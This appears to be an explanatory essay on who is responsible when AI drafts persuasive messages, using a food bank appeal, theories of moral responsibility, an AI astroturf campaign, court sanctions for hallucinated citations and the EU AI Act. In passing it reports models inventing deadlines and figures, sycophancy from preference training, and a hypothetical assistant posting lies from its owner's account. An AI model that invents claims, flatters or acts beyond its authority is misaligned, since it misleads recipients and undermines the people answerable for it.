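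Emotional appeals are harder to judge. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander assess methods separately from motives, so in their view it can be wrong to play on exaggerated fears even to get somebody to eat more fruit. A fundraiser can fairly make a donor sad about hungry children if there are hungry children nearby. One way to test an appeal is to ask whether the donor would still feel the same way if they knew all the facts. They would still be concerned about the rising demand for food parcels, but not alarmed about Friday.

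The principles require designers to respect users' privacy at least as much as their own, and to look closely at anything that passes personal information to a third party. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a computer game that finds a player's iron deficiency in online medical records and makes a spinach character the hero. Its aim is kind, but the player never agreed to it. The donor's October letter about her husband raises the same problem for the food bank. She didn't write it to help the charity time an appeal for a gift in his memory. If the fundraiser pastes it into a commercial model, they also pass it to a company the donor has never dealt with.

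A "golden rule" protects the recipient's interests by forbidding you to persuade people of anything you wouldn't consent to be persuaded of yourself. This would stop a fundraiser from pressing a pensioner for a monthly gift that the pensioner can't afford. But the rule covers what the persuader asks people to do, not the methods used to persuade them. A fundraiser who would happily give to a food bank could follow it and still use the false deadline, so the rule about truth is still needed. Another principle requires persuaders to disclose their motives and methods unless this would seriously undermine an ethical goal, but almost any charity could claim that exception.

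Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also hold persuaders responsible only for outcomes they intended or could reasonably have predicted. Someone who persuades a stranger to eat a kumquat isn't responsible if the stranger dies of a very rare allergy, but would be if the allergy were common. An invented figure in an AI draft is much more like the common allergy, because the sender could reasonably have predicted it.

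### Undiminished or sole?

"Fully responsible" can mean that the sender is as responsible for the message as if they had written every word, or that only the sender is responsible. Duerr and Gloor don't say which they mean, but their argument can support only the first meaning, because all its premises about responsibility concern the sender. To establish the second, they would also have to show that nobody else could have foreseen or prevented the false claim. That would be hard, since developers train the models and employers may set the deadlines and targets.

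Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander follow the ethicist Kenneth Andersen, who held that all the parties to persuasion "share full moral accountability" for its outcome. If Brian talks Fannie into murdering Jeff, Brian's persuasion doesn't reduce Fannie's responsibility, and he is responsible too. Blame can't be split between people like a debt. If it could, a murderer could halve their own share by finding an accomplice.

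Taken literally, Andersen's view also applies to the person who was persuaded, which is too harsh on a deceived donor. The donor chose to give the £20, but didn't know that the deadline was false and had no easy way to check.

Two senders can both be fully responsible for their messages and still deserve different amounts of blame. A fundraiser who makes up a deadline has lied, while one who leaves in the model's deadline without knowing that it is false has been careless, which is usually less bad. The careless fundraiser deserves the same blame as one who copies an old deadline from last year's newsletter without checking it, because they have made the same mistake. A sender may deserve less blame because they didn't know that a claim was false, but it makes no difference whether the claim came from a model, a newsletter or a colleague.

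### Answering for the food bank's email

If the fundraiser knows that the food bank has enough money and sends the Friday sentence anyway, they have lied to the donor, even though the model wrote it. If they don't know and send it without asking, they have risked misleading the donor. They might have a better excuse if the director had wrongly told them that the food bank was about to close, since they could reasonably believe the director.

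The £20 figure is a less serious lapse, because it exaggerates something true. But the fundraiser could have checked the accounts, which would have shown that the money lasts a family three days.

The line about a worrying winter contains no factual claim that anyone could correct. If it reaches the donor whose husband has died, the fundraiser still has to answer for it, because the donor's letter was in the food bank's own records. Blame is harder to assign, because a fundraiser who had never heard of the letter and had no reason to expect one is more like Alessandra than like someone who knew about it and didn't bother to look.

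If the email has already gone out, the food bank should tell every recipient that it was never about to close, correct the £20 figure and offer to return gifts people made because of the deadline. It could truthfully add that a model invented the deadline, but donors would also need to know that nobody at the food bank checked the email before sending it.

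## What if others share the blame, or nobody reads each message?

So far, the fundraiser has had one email to check and as much time as they wanted. Many senders have more emails to check and less time. A manager decides how many emails go out each day, and a developer trained the model that writes them. If these people helped cause a false claim, it may seem unfair to hold the sender fully responsible. A charity that sends thousands of drafts may not have an editor to check each one.

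### What developers and employers contribute

The best argument for sharing responsibility is based on what developers and employers can foresee. Developers know that training on people's preferences can make drafts more confident than the facts justify. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, similarly argues that this training can reward sycophancy at the expense of users' autonomy. A company that releases such a model can predict that some users will send slanted or false text, though not which users.

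Developers can also prevent far more errors than any sender can. Suppose people use a model for 100 million drafts a month, and 2% of the drafts contain an invented figure. Halving that rate would keep invented figures out of a million drafts a month, while even the most careful fundraiser can correct only their own drafts.

Employers control how much time workers have for checking. A fundraiser who has to send 400 emails in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If checking a donor's record takes three minutes, they could properly check only 140. Bach, Bach and Bolton (2026), in *Principles of Responsible Work*, describe this as a paradox. Using AI responsibly takes time, but employers want AI to save time, so they reward careless use. When something goes wrong, the manager can blame the worker's bad work while the worker blames the manager for rushing them.

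*What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era* (Engelland, 2026) describes how a whole company failed to check an AI-written slogan. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called the Tank with a "Tank Day" on 18 May and a slogan about slapping it on the desk. On that date in 1980, the South Korean army sent tanks into Gwangju to crush a pro-democracy uprising and killed hundreds of civilians. The slogan reminded older Koreans of a student whom police tortured to death in 1987. The police had claimed that he dropped dead when an officer slapped a desk.

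According to the company, a team in a hurry had asked an AI for slogans and picked one without thinking of the date. The campaign went through four approval stages and seven sign-offs, several of them from people who hadn't opened the file. The company skipped the legal review to save time. It then removed members of the team, and the head of Starbucks Korea was gone within a week. Engelland argues that these dismissals didn't address the real problem, which was that signing without reading had come to feel normal. That is a fair criticism of the managers, but it doesn't excuse the people who signed without reading, because they could have opened the file.

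*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) divides responsibility in much the same way. An organisation that builds AI into its work is responsible for that choice, and the design of a model that invents references contributes to the harm. But the user is still responsible for asking for evidence to support a fixed conclusion and then presenting the result as objective.

### Blaming the nearest person

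When an automated system fails, the person nearest to the failure sometimes gets blamed despite having had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Journalists initially blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the designers had given them the wrong information, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

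In another example, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The plane crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. Elish regards a moral crumple zone as more than ordinary scapegoating because the blame comes from how people design and certify the system.

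A fundraiser with one email isn't in this position, because they can read the whole draft, look at the accounts and wait until tomorrow. A fundraiser with 63 seconds per email is much closer to it, especially if they could lose their job for working slowly. Bach and colleagues hold that a person who operates an AI tool is always responsible for what it does, but they add that this person must have real power to reject the tool's work, or they become a scapegoat. A manager who takes that power away should therefore answer for the errors the fundraiser had no time to find, though the fundraiser still has to answer for any they noticed and sent anyway.

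Elish draws on a few well-known accidents, and mostly on how the American media covered them. This evidence shows how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens.

### When the AI takes the blame

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that blame can also shift the other way, from a person to an AI. They asked 113 students to chat by text with a partner and agree on which five of nine people should go in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script that either led to an agreement or prevented one. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, an app that suggested replies written by AI. Afterwards, the students assigned percentages of responsibility for the outcome. The analysis covered 98 conversations.

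| Share of responsibility after a failed conversation | WhatsApp | App with AI suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The partner | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| The student | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| The AI | Not an option | The rest, about 16% |

A few students who blamed the AI heavily raised its average share of the blame, which was 7.5% with extreme answers removed. After successful conversations, students gave the AI almost no credit, and the app made no significant difference to how much responsibility they gave their partner. They did trust their partner more when they used the app with AI suggestions, whether the conversation succeeded or failed.

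The partner never used the suggested replies, so the AI received some of the blame for messages it hadn't written. If donors react the same way, a fundraiser could escape some of the blame for a false deadline by mentioning that AI was involved.

However, the students' answers had to add up to 100%, so any blame given to the AI reduced somebody else's share. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people would blame the AI while holding the partner just as responsible. It was also small, with 24 students in each of the two groups whose conversations failed, and the two apps may have differed in other ways.

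### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can happen with machines that learn. Normally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. The operator has control over the machine because the manual describes what it will do. But no manual can fully describe a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from passenger traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

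Language models fit part of this description, because neither developers nor users can predict exactly what a model will write. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who ask chatbots for advice, warns that this unpredictability encourages "mutual deflection", in which everyone involved points to the system's complexity to play down their own part. But the fundraiser can read a draft before it does any harm, so they don't have to predict what it will say.

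Matthias considers having a human check a program that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines. This is less true of emails, because people can often check a draft faster than they can write one. The responsibility gap is therefore a threat mainly when nobody reads the drafts.

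In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman finds that some philosophers doubt responsibility gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and others think they are a serious problem. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates one. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that gaps are sometimes welcome, because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option does some wrong. The fundraiser who sends a false deadline doesn't face such a choice, because they can leave the deadline out.

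*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, offers a more useful reply for unread emails. It describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car then, but knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that people can be responsible for a harm they didn't control at the time if they helped cause it, could weigh the risks, and knew or should have known what kind of harm might follow. A charity that sends unread drafts meets these conditions, because it is well known that models invent figures and dates. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility could remain if the kind of harm was unforeseeable.

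### Several people can each be fully responsible

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he would be callous to call the death bad luck and walk away. The parents can ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

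Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. An engineer has written software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and the owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. The car crashes in fog, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both people must answer for it. He quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that calling someone fully responsible "is not to say that he is solely responsible". The Friday deadline is similar, because a developer released a model that sometimes invents deadlines and a fundraiser left one in an email, so the donor can expect answers from both.

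Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this kind of faultless answerability as real moral responsibility. Being answerable in this way also requires fairly little of people. The lorry driver may only have to say that he did his best and explain why it wasn't enough. From this account, the donor can learn who owes them an explanation, but not who deserves blame or who should return the £20.

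Dividing responsibility into shares also has a practical drawback, because it can lead everyone to skip a worthwhile check. In the earlier example, checking a deadline costs £10, and a false deadline would do £2,000 of harm. With a 1% chance of an error, the expected harm is £20, so the check is worthwhile. But if the fundraiser, the manager, the director and the developer each count only a quarter of the harm as theirs, each compares the £10 cost with £5 of expected harm and decides not to check.

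The sign-offs at Starbucks Korea show how this can happen. If seven people had read the campaign independently, each with a 50% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that they all missed it would have been under 1%. But people have less reason to open a file when they expect six colleagues to look at it.

If all four people at the food bank counted the full £20, they might all check the deadline, at a cost of £40, so they need to agree on who checks it. The sender is usually the best choice because they are closest to the facts. The manager is then responsible for giving the sender enough time, and the developer for how often the model invents things. The same reasoning counts against holding the sender solely responsible, since a developer who expects senders to take all the blame has less reason to make the model accurate.

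### What professionals and AI companies expect

Engelland reports that 47% of respondents to a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, the largest group, placed final responsibility for an AI-assisted error on the individual professional.

People answer differently when the question is about reducing harm in general. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 48.9% of responses named regulators and government bodies as key players in addressing AI's harms, and 46.7% named AI companies, with some naming both. One participant's reason was "They built it." The two surveys are compatible because someone can expect a lawyer to answer for a mistake in a letter and still want the developer to make such mistakes rarer.

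AI companies' terms also place much of the risk on users. Bach and colleagues note that, under OpenAI's terms, people use its product at their own risk. They think a responsible person can still use such a product, provided the user supervises its output.

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 banned using its services for manipulation, deception, political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content in September 2025, but still prohibited deceptive political uses and voter targeting. Companies revise these policies often, so a campaign needs to check the latest version. A fundraiser who knowingly sent a false deadline would have broken OpenAI's rule against deception. But a company that knows its model invents deadlines can't escape its own moral responsibility by publishing such a rule, just as the food bank couldn't by adding a disclaimer to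 its email.

### Ten thousand donor emails

Now suppose the food bank wants to send 10,000 emails, each adapted to one donor. Reading them for one minute each would take about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. It could read a random sample instead. If a share p of the emails is faulty, a sample of n emails misses every fault with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Each email in the sample has a 1 − p chance of being sound, and multiplying these chances together gives the probability that they all are. If 1% of the emails are faulty, the food bank has to read 299 to bring that probability below 5%, which takes about five hours.

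A clean sample doesn't mean that all the emails are sound:

| Faulty emails among the 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 299 contains none of them |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 1 | 97% |

These figures also assume that the reader notices every fault in the sample. If the reader catches each fault with probability d, the formula becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ. In the advice experiment described earlier, people rejected only 39% of the wrong advice. At that rate, someone reading a sample of 299 emails would catch no faults 31% of the time, and the food bank would have to read 767 emails to bring that below 5%.

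Sampling works well for faults that many emails share, but badly for a fault that affects a single donor. If the Friday deadline is in every email, the food bank could find it by checking the first one. The email to the widow who wrote in October has about a 3% chance of being in the sample, and nothing in the other emails would alert the reader to her letter.

A better plan is to treat these two kinds of fault differently. The food bank can check the shared claims once and insert them as fixed text that the model can't reword. It can then read all the emails going to donors who have recently written in, which takes less than seven hours if there are 400. Reading a random sample of the rest would help catch problems nobody expected.

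Even then, the food bank has to answer for the emails that nobody read. Matthias makes a similar point about lifts. A particular lift may fail even if 97% of them run almost perfectly, so he thinks the statistic can't settle who is responsible for the failure. A food bank that relies on a clean sample has accepted the risk of some faulty emails. That may be reasonable if the likely fault is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is a false claim that the charity is closing.

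### Comments in other people's names

A campaign in California shows what can go wrong when someone sends persuasive messages in bulk. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, considered a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. Government Technology, republishing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reported that CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", had generated more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the proposal.

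The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, and an agency spokesperson called the number of comments unusually high. Campaigners quoted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents Identities* (2026) said that some comments used people's names without their knowledge or consent. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate in March 2026. It is unclear whether the comments changed the result, since some board members might have voted against the proposal anyway.

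The person named at the bottom of a message may therefore not be its sender. A resident who read a draft comment and agreed to submit it is its sender, even if they changed nothing, but a resident who never saw the comment isn't responsible for it. In that case, the sender is whoever decided to submit it, and anyone who knowingly supplied the names or the software for this purpose is responsible too.

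Checking the text of each comment wouldn't have solved the problem either, because every sentence about the cost of a new water heater could be true and the comments would still mislead the board about how many residents had written to it. Somebody has to contact the people named to find out whether they agreed. If 5% of the comments were unauthorised, a random sample of 59 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one person who hadn't agreed, though some might not reply. The agency's staff tried to verify a small sample. The organiser could have avoided the problem more easily by recording each person's approval before submitting anything in their name.

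### Agents that send without review

When an AI agent talks to donors by itself, the fundraiser has no draft to edit. Suppose a donor asks the food bank's agent whether the charity is in trouble, and the agent replies that the food bank may close on Friday. Nobody at the charity saw that reply before it was sent. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) uses the term "proxy gap" for cases like this, in which a system represents a person but acts independently enough to weaken that person's knowledge and control. The stakes may also be higher, because conversations have persuaded people more than static messages in most of the larger experiments.

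The Stanford HAI essay *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a more extreme hypothetical case. An assistant overhears its owner complaining about a coworker, logs into the owner's Twitter account and posts damaging lies about the coworker. The owner didn't write, read or ask for the posts, but has to answer for the decision to let the assistant post in their name. The essay suggests that people might one day need insurance before letting an agent speak publicly for them.

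The reasoning about the driver with epilepsy also applies to such agents, though Duerr and Gloor's claim doesn't. The food bank chose to let an agent speak in its name, knowing that agents sometimes make things up. Bach and colleagues likewise hold the operator responsible for what an agent does, whether or not anyone is watching.

The food bank's responsibility therefore begins with setting up the agent. It has to give the agent accurate facts and a goal that doesn't reward pressuring donors, since "raise as much as possible" risks the same problem as the profit dial in the die-rolling experiment. It also has to limit what the agent can do, for example by barring it from making claims about the charity's finances beyond an approved statement and having it pass bereaved donors to staff.

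Supervision is harder than editing, because the food bank discovers a false claim only after a donor has read it. Suppose the agent has 500 conversations a day and makes a false claim in 1% of them, while staff read a random 5% of the transcripts. Even if staff notice every false claim they read, the agent will on average have misled 20 donors over about four days by the time they find the first. The food bank then has to stop the agent, fix the cause and search the other transcripts for the remaining 19 donors, so it can correct what the agent told them and offer to return their gifts.

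## What do laws and professional rules require of the sender?

A food bank that misleads donors owes them a correction whatever the law says, but a regulator or judge can act only if somebody has broken a rule. Most of the relevant rules are older than language models. The main exception is Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

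### Which messages need a label

The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) says that employees who follow their organisation's instructions are not separate deployers. The charity would therefore have to add the label and pay any fine, even though the fundraiser sends the message. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

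Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people can read it. It must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that matters to society at large, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. An AI-written article about hunger on the food bank's website would probably qualify. Many persuasive messages would not:

- Private correspondence is not published, even if it is professional. This covers the email to the lapsed donor.
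- Advertising text needs no label unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.
- People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. A resident can use a model to write to the local paper about gas boilers without labelling the letter, but a boiler company can't if an employee writes it on the company's behalf.
- Organisations outside the EU are exempt if they don't expect anyone in the EU to read the text, so a British charity writing only to British donors has no duty under the Act.

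An appeal to 10,000 donors is harder to classify. If everyone gets the same text, it resembles a newsletter, which can count as published even if people have to subscribe. If a model adapts each email to one donor, the appeal looks more like private correspondence, although the emails may contain the same claims and reach just as many people. The guidelines don't include an example like this.

Another part of Article 50 applies to AI agents that talk to donors directly. The company supplying the agent must design it to tell people that it is an AI and whom it acts for. This requirement doesn't apply to replies that a person properly reviews and sends, but the European Commission warns that the possibility of human review is not enough.

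### What counts as review

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. For the food bank's article, a reviewer would need to compare the figures with the accounts. A volunteer who writes well but knows nothing about the charity's finances probably couldn't do this.

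A cursory check doesn't count as human review because it doesn't test whether the content is accurate. Someone who corrects the spelling of "Friday" in a message saying a food bank will close has not found out whether that is true. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, rules out checks of spelling or grammar alone. The Commission's guidelines also rule out automated review, quick approval without engaging with the content, and the mere existence of an editorial policy. In one of their examples, AI-generated articles still need a label after a second AI system has reviewed and edited them and a human editor has then checked the grammar.

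A reviewer who checks every fact and finds nothing wrong meets the review requirement without changing the text. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard simplifies this when it tells marketing teams that public-interest text needs a label "unless meaningfully edited by a human".

The exemption can also lapse after somebody has approved the text. Suppose the fundraiser checks the article and then asks the model to make it punchier. Under the guidelines, text that AI has modified, supplemented or reformulated after sign-off counts as AI-generated, and any "substantive" AI change voids the exemption. It isn't clear how much rewording counts as substantive. Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, a paper on academic revision, points out that words such as "may" and "suggests" can be part of a claim. If the punchier version turns "demand may rise" into "demand will rise", that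 one-word change alters the prediction. The simplest precaution is to review the text after the model's final edit.

The second condition is editorial responsibility, which the guidelines define as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it, and readers should be able to find a name and contact details easily. EU media law uses the same phrase for effective control over what a media service publishes and how that content is organised, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for it, but the AI Act requires someone to be legally answerable. A charity can't meet the condition by saying that "the team" approved an article if no person or organisation accepts responsibility for it.

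### What happens without a label

An organisation that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Authorities should consider whether the breach was negligent or intentional, and anyone can complain to them.

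These fines are for failing to label the text, not for making false claims in it. If a careful reviewer misses an error, the organisation may still qualify for the exemption, but other laws determine whether it is liable for the claim. Labelling a false claim doesn't make it lawful. According to the guidelines, misleading advertising remains illegal even if the advertiser discloses a deepfake.

Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the exemption also doesn't remove the AI developer's separate duty to mark the text in a way that computers can detect. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to putting an invisible watermark in text longer than 200 tokens. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, reports that Anthropic now does this worldwide for its new models. An article without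 a visible label may therefore still carry a watermark, but a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

### Court filings

Courts have more experience than any other institution with people who sign persuasive text drafted by AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a brief, which is written to persuade a judge, certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule also applies to people who represent themselves.

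In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas applied this rule to five lawyers who signed the same documents. Lexos had accused the retailer Overstock of infringing its patents on changing a website's cursor image. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of a key term. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with over 30 years' experience, drafted Lexos's reply and used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. In one request, he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion.

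The judge listed 11 problems with the resulting brief. One case didn't exist, several quotations attributed to real cases were invented, and some real decisions didn't support the argument, including one that contradicted it. The judge remarked on how strong and specific the false material was. Seth had asked ChatGPT for text that supported a conclusion, much as a fundraiser might ask for the most persuasive appeal possible, and it produced evidence to fit that conclusion.

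Overstock's lawyers found the errors in the AI-generated brief, and the judge later ordered all five of Lexos's lawyers to explain themselves. The judge's fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026).

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seth | Used ChatGPT and didn't check the results | $5,000 |
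| Joe, the lead lawyer | Never read it | $3,000 |
| Kula, a senior lawyer | Never read it | $3,000 |
| Cooper, the local lawyer who filed it | Read it but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| Doell, a junior lawyer | Made minor edits; nobody expected him to check the law | None |

Seth also lost permission to appear in the case and had to report himself to the authorities that license him. He had told the judge that he alone was to blame and asked her to punish nobody else. She refused, holding that each signer had to make a reasonable inquiry and could not delegate that duty to a colleague. She judged them by what a reasonable lawyer would have done, although none of them had meant to deceive the court. Even Doell broke the rule, but the judge thought his superiors had put him in an "untenable position", and she imposed no further sanction on him.

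People at a charity would recognize two of the excuses. Joe and Kula said they had no reason to expect a problem because their firm had banned the use of AI. The judge replied that a ban without training, enforcement or checking wasn't enough, particularly when the firm worked with outside lawyers whom the ban didn't cover. Seth said that humans had written about 95% of the brief. The judge doubted the figure and thought the excuse showed that Seth didn't appreciate how serious the error was, since the argument depended on the false authorities.

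Seth's violation was using a tool he didn't understand and leaving its results unchecked. The judge did not object to the use of AI as such. Other courts might have judged the lawyers' good faith more leniently. The judge noted in the decision that the federal appeals court covering New York requires proof of bad faith when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side.

### Old duties and new certificates

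A second decision from the same month shows why some judges see no need for special AI rules. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court in the American South fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Two of the 21 errors concerned the facts of her own case, so checking a legal database would not have caught them all. Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and mentioned AI only when the court asked directly.

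The same court had earlier considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. Florida's court rules, by contrast, now require people to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Because this requirement specifies what to check, it may work better than a general reminder that the signer is responsible. The library also cites research in which specialist legal tools produced false material 17% to 33% of the time, so paying for one doesn't remove the need to check.

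Admitting an error can reduce the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third had received the document at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway. By contrast, a New York lawyer whose AI errors had already led to sanctions that ended the case had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge said the New York lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

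A database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin listed 2,184 such cases worldwide by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The Kansas decision cites a count of 509 from the previous November. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It includes people without lawyers and leaves out errors nobody noticed. Since nobody knows how many filings use AI, the count can't show what share of signers fail to check.

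### Advertising and consumer law

An advertiser is responsible for the claims in its advertisements, whatever tool wrote them. Under the UK's advertising code, an organisation must have documentary evidence for its objective claims before it publishes them. The code covers charities' requests for donations, including those sent by email, so the food bank would need figures to support the £20 claim before sending its email. The Advertising Standards Authority can publish a ruling against an organisation and tell it to withdraw an advertisement, but can't fine it. The UK's fundraising code separately bans misleading appeals.

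One organisation can be responsible for labelling an advertisement as AI-generated while another is responsible for the claims in it. Suppose a supplement company hires an agency to produce an advertisement and takes no part in deciding whether the agency uses AI. Under the EU guidelines, the company is not a deployer, so the agency would have to add any label the AI Act requires. The company would still be responsible under consumer law for a false claim that its pills cure insomnia.

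US regulators have been less consistent about the companies that make writing tools. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, an AI writing company, of giving users the means to deceive people, because its service could produce detailed customer reviews containing facts the user had never supplied. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the agency cancelled that settlement after deciding that its complaint did not show a breach of the law. Businesses that write or buy fake reviews still break a separate US rule, whether or not they use AI.

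### Medical journals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, holds human authors responsible for any AI-assisted material they submit. They can't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't be held responsible for the accuracy or originality of the work. They must also tell the journal how they used AI, even if they checked the result carefully. A journal can reject the paper or, after publication, correct or retract it.

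Some researchers want a stricter division of labour. Rudkin describes a framework by Nussbaum and Bekerman in which people must write the first draft and make all decisions about what the evidence means, while AI may only look for problems in the draft afterwards. The food bank does the reverse, with the model writing the draft and the fundraiser looking for problems.

### How the rules compare

| Rules | Who answers | Review required | Does review remove a duty to disclose AI? | Possible sanction |
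| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The organisation or professional using the AI | A check of substance and facts, if there is no label | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US Rule 11 | Everyone who signs or files the document | A reasonable inquiry into the law and facts | Rule 11 has no such duty, though some courts have their own AI rules | Fines, training or loss of permission to appear |
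| UK advertising code | The advertiser | Evidence for objective claims before publication | There is no general duty to disclose AI | Withdrawal and a published ruling |
| Medical journal recommendations | The human authors | Authors must ensure that the work is accurate | No | Rejection, correction or retraction |

Under all four, the sender is no less responsible because a model wrote the words, but none makes the sender solely responsible for everything that went wrong. The Kansas judge held five people to the same duty and then penalized them differently according to their fault. The AI Act gives the developer and the publisher separate duties, and neither can avoid a fine by blaming the other.

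A sender can still be the only person penalized. Rule 11 covers people who submit documents to a court, so the Kansas judge had no reason to decide whether ChatGPT's developer had done anything wrong. A regulator may also pursue a toolmaker and then change its mind, as the cancelled Rytr settlement shows. These outcomes reflect what each body has the power to decide, and they are weak evidence that developers bear no responsibility.

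### Could the EU exemption reward nominal review?

The AI Act gives publishers a reason to say that they have reviewed a text, since a label tends to reduce readers' trust. But a proper review takes time. If a charity publishes 100 AI-written articles a month, checking each for half an hour takes 50 hours, while glancing at each for a minute takes less than two. Readers see no label in either case. In the largest editing experiment, most people left AI drafts unchanged, which suggests that many would be tempted to only glance at them.

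Under the guidelines, a glance clearly isn't enough, but a regulator would have to work out afterwards whether someone had reviewed the text properly or only glanced at it. Under the code of practice, organisations other than news media commit to having a review policy and publishing contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, according to Orrick. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that their internal processes can be proportionate to their size. Regulators may ask organisations that don't sign more questions about how they comply. A policy doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the text, though. Joe and Kula's firm had a policy on AI, and its lawyers still signed a brief that nobody had verified.

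A list of each factual claim, the document that supports it and the person who checked it would be a better record than an edit history. For the £20 figure, the entry could be one line citing a page of the accounts. An edit history wouldn't prove careful review, since even the light edit of the food bank's email would look diligent there.

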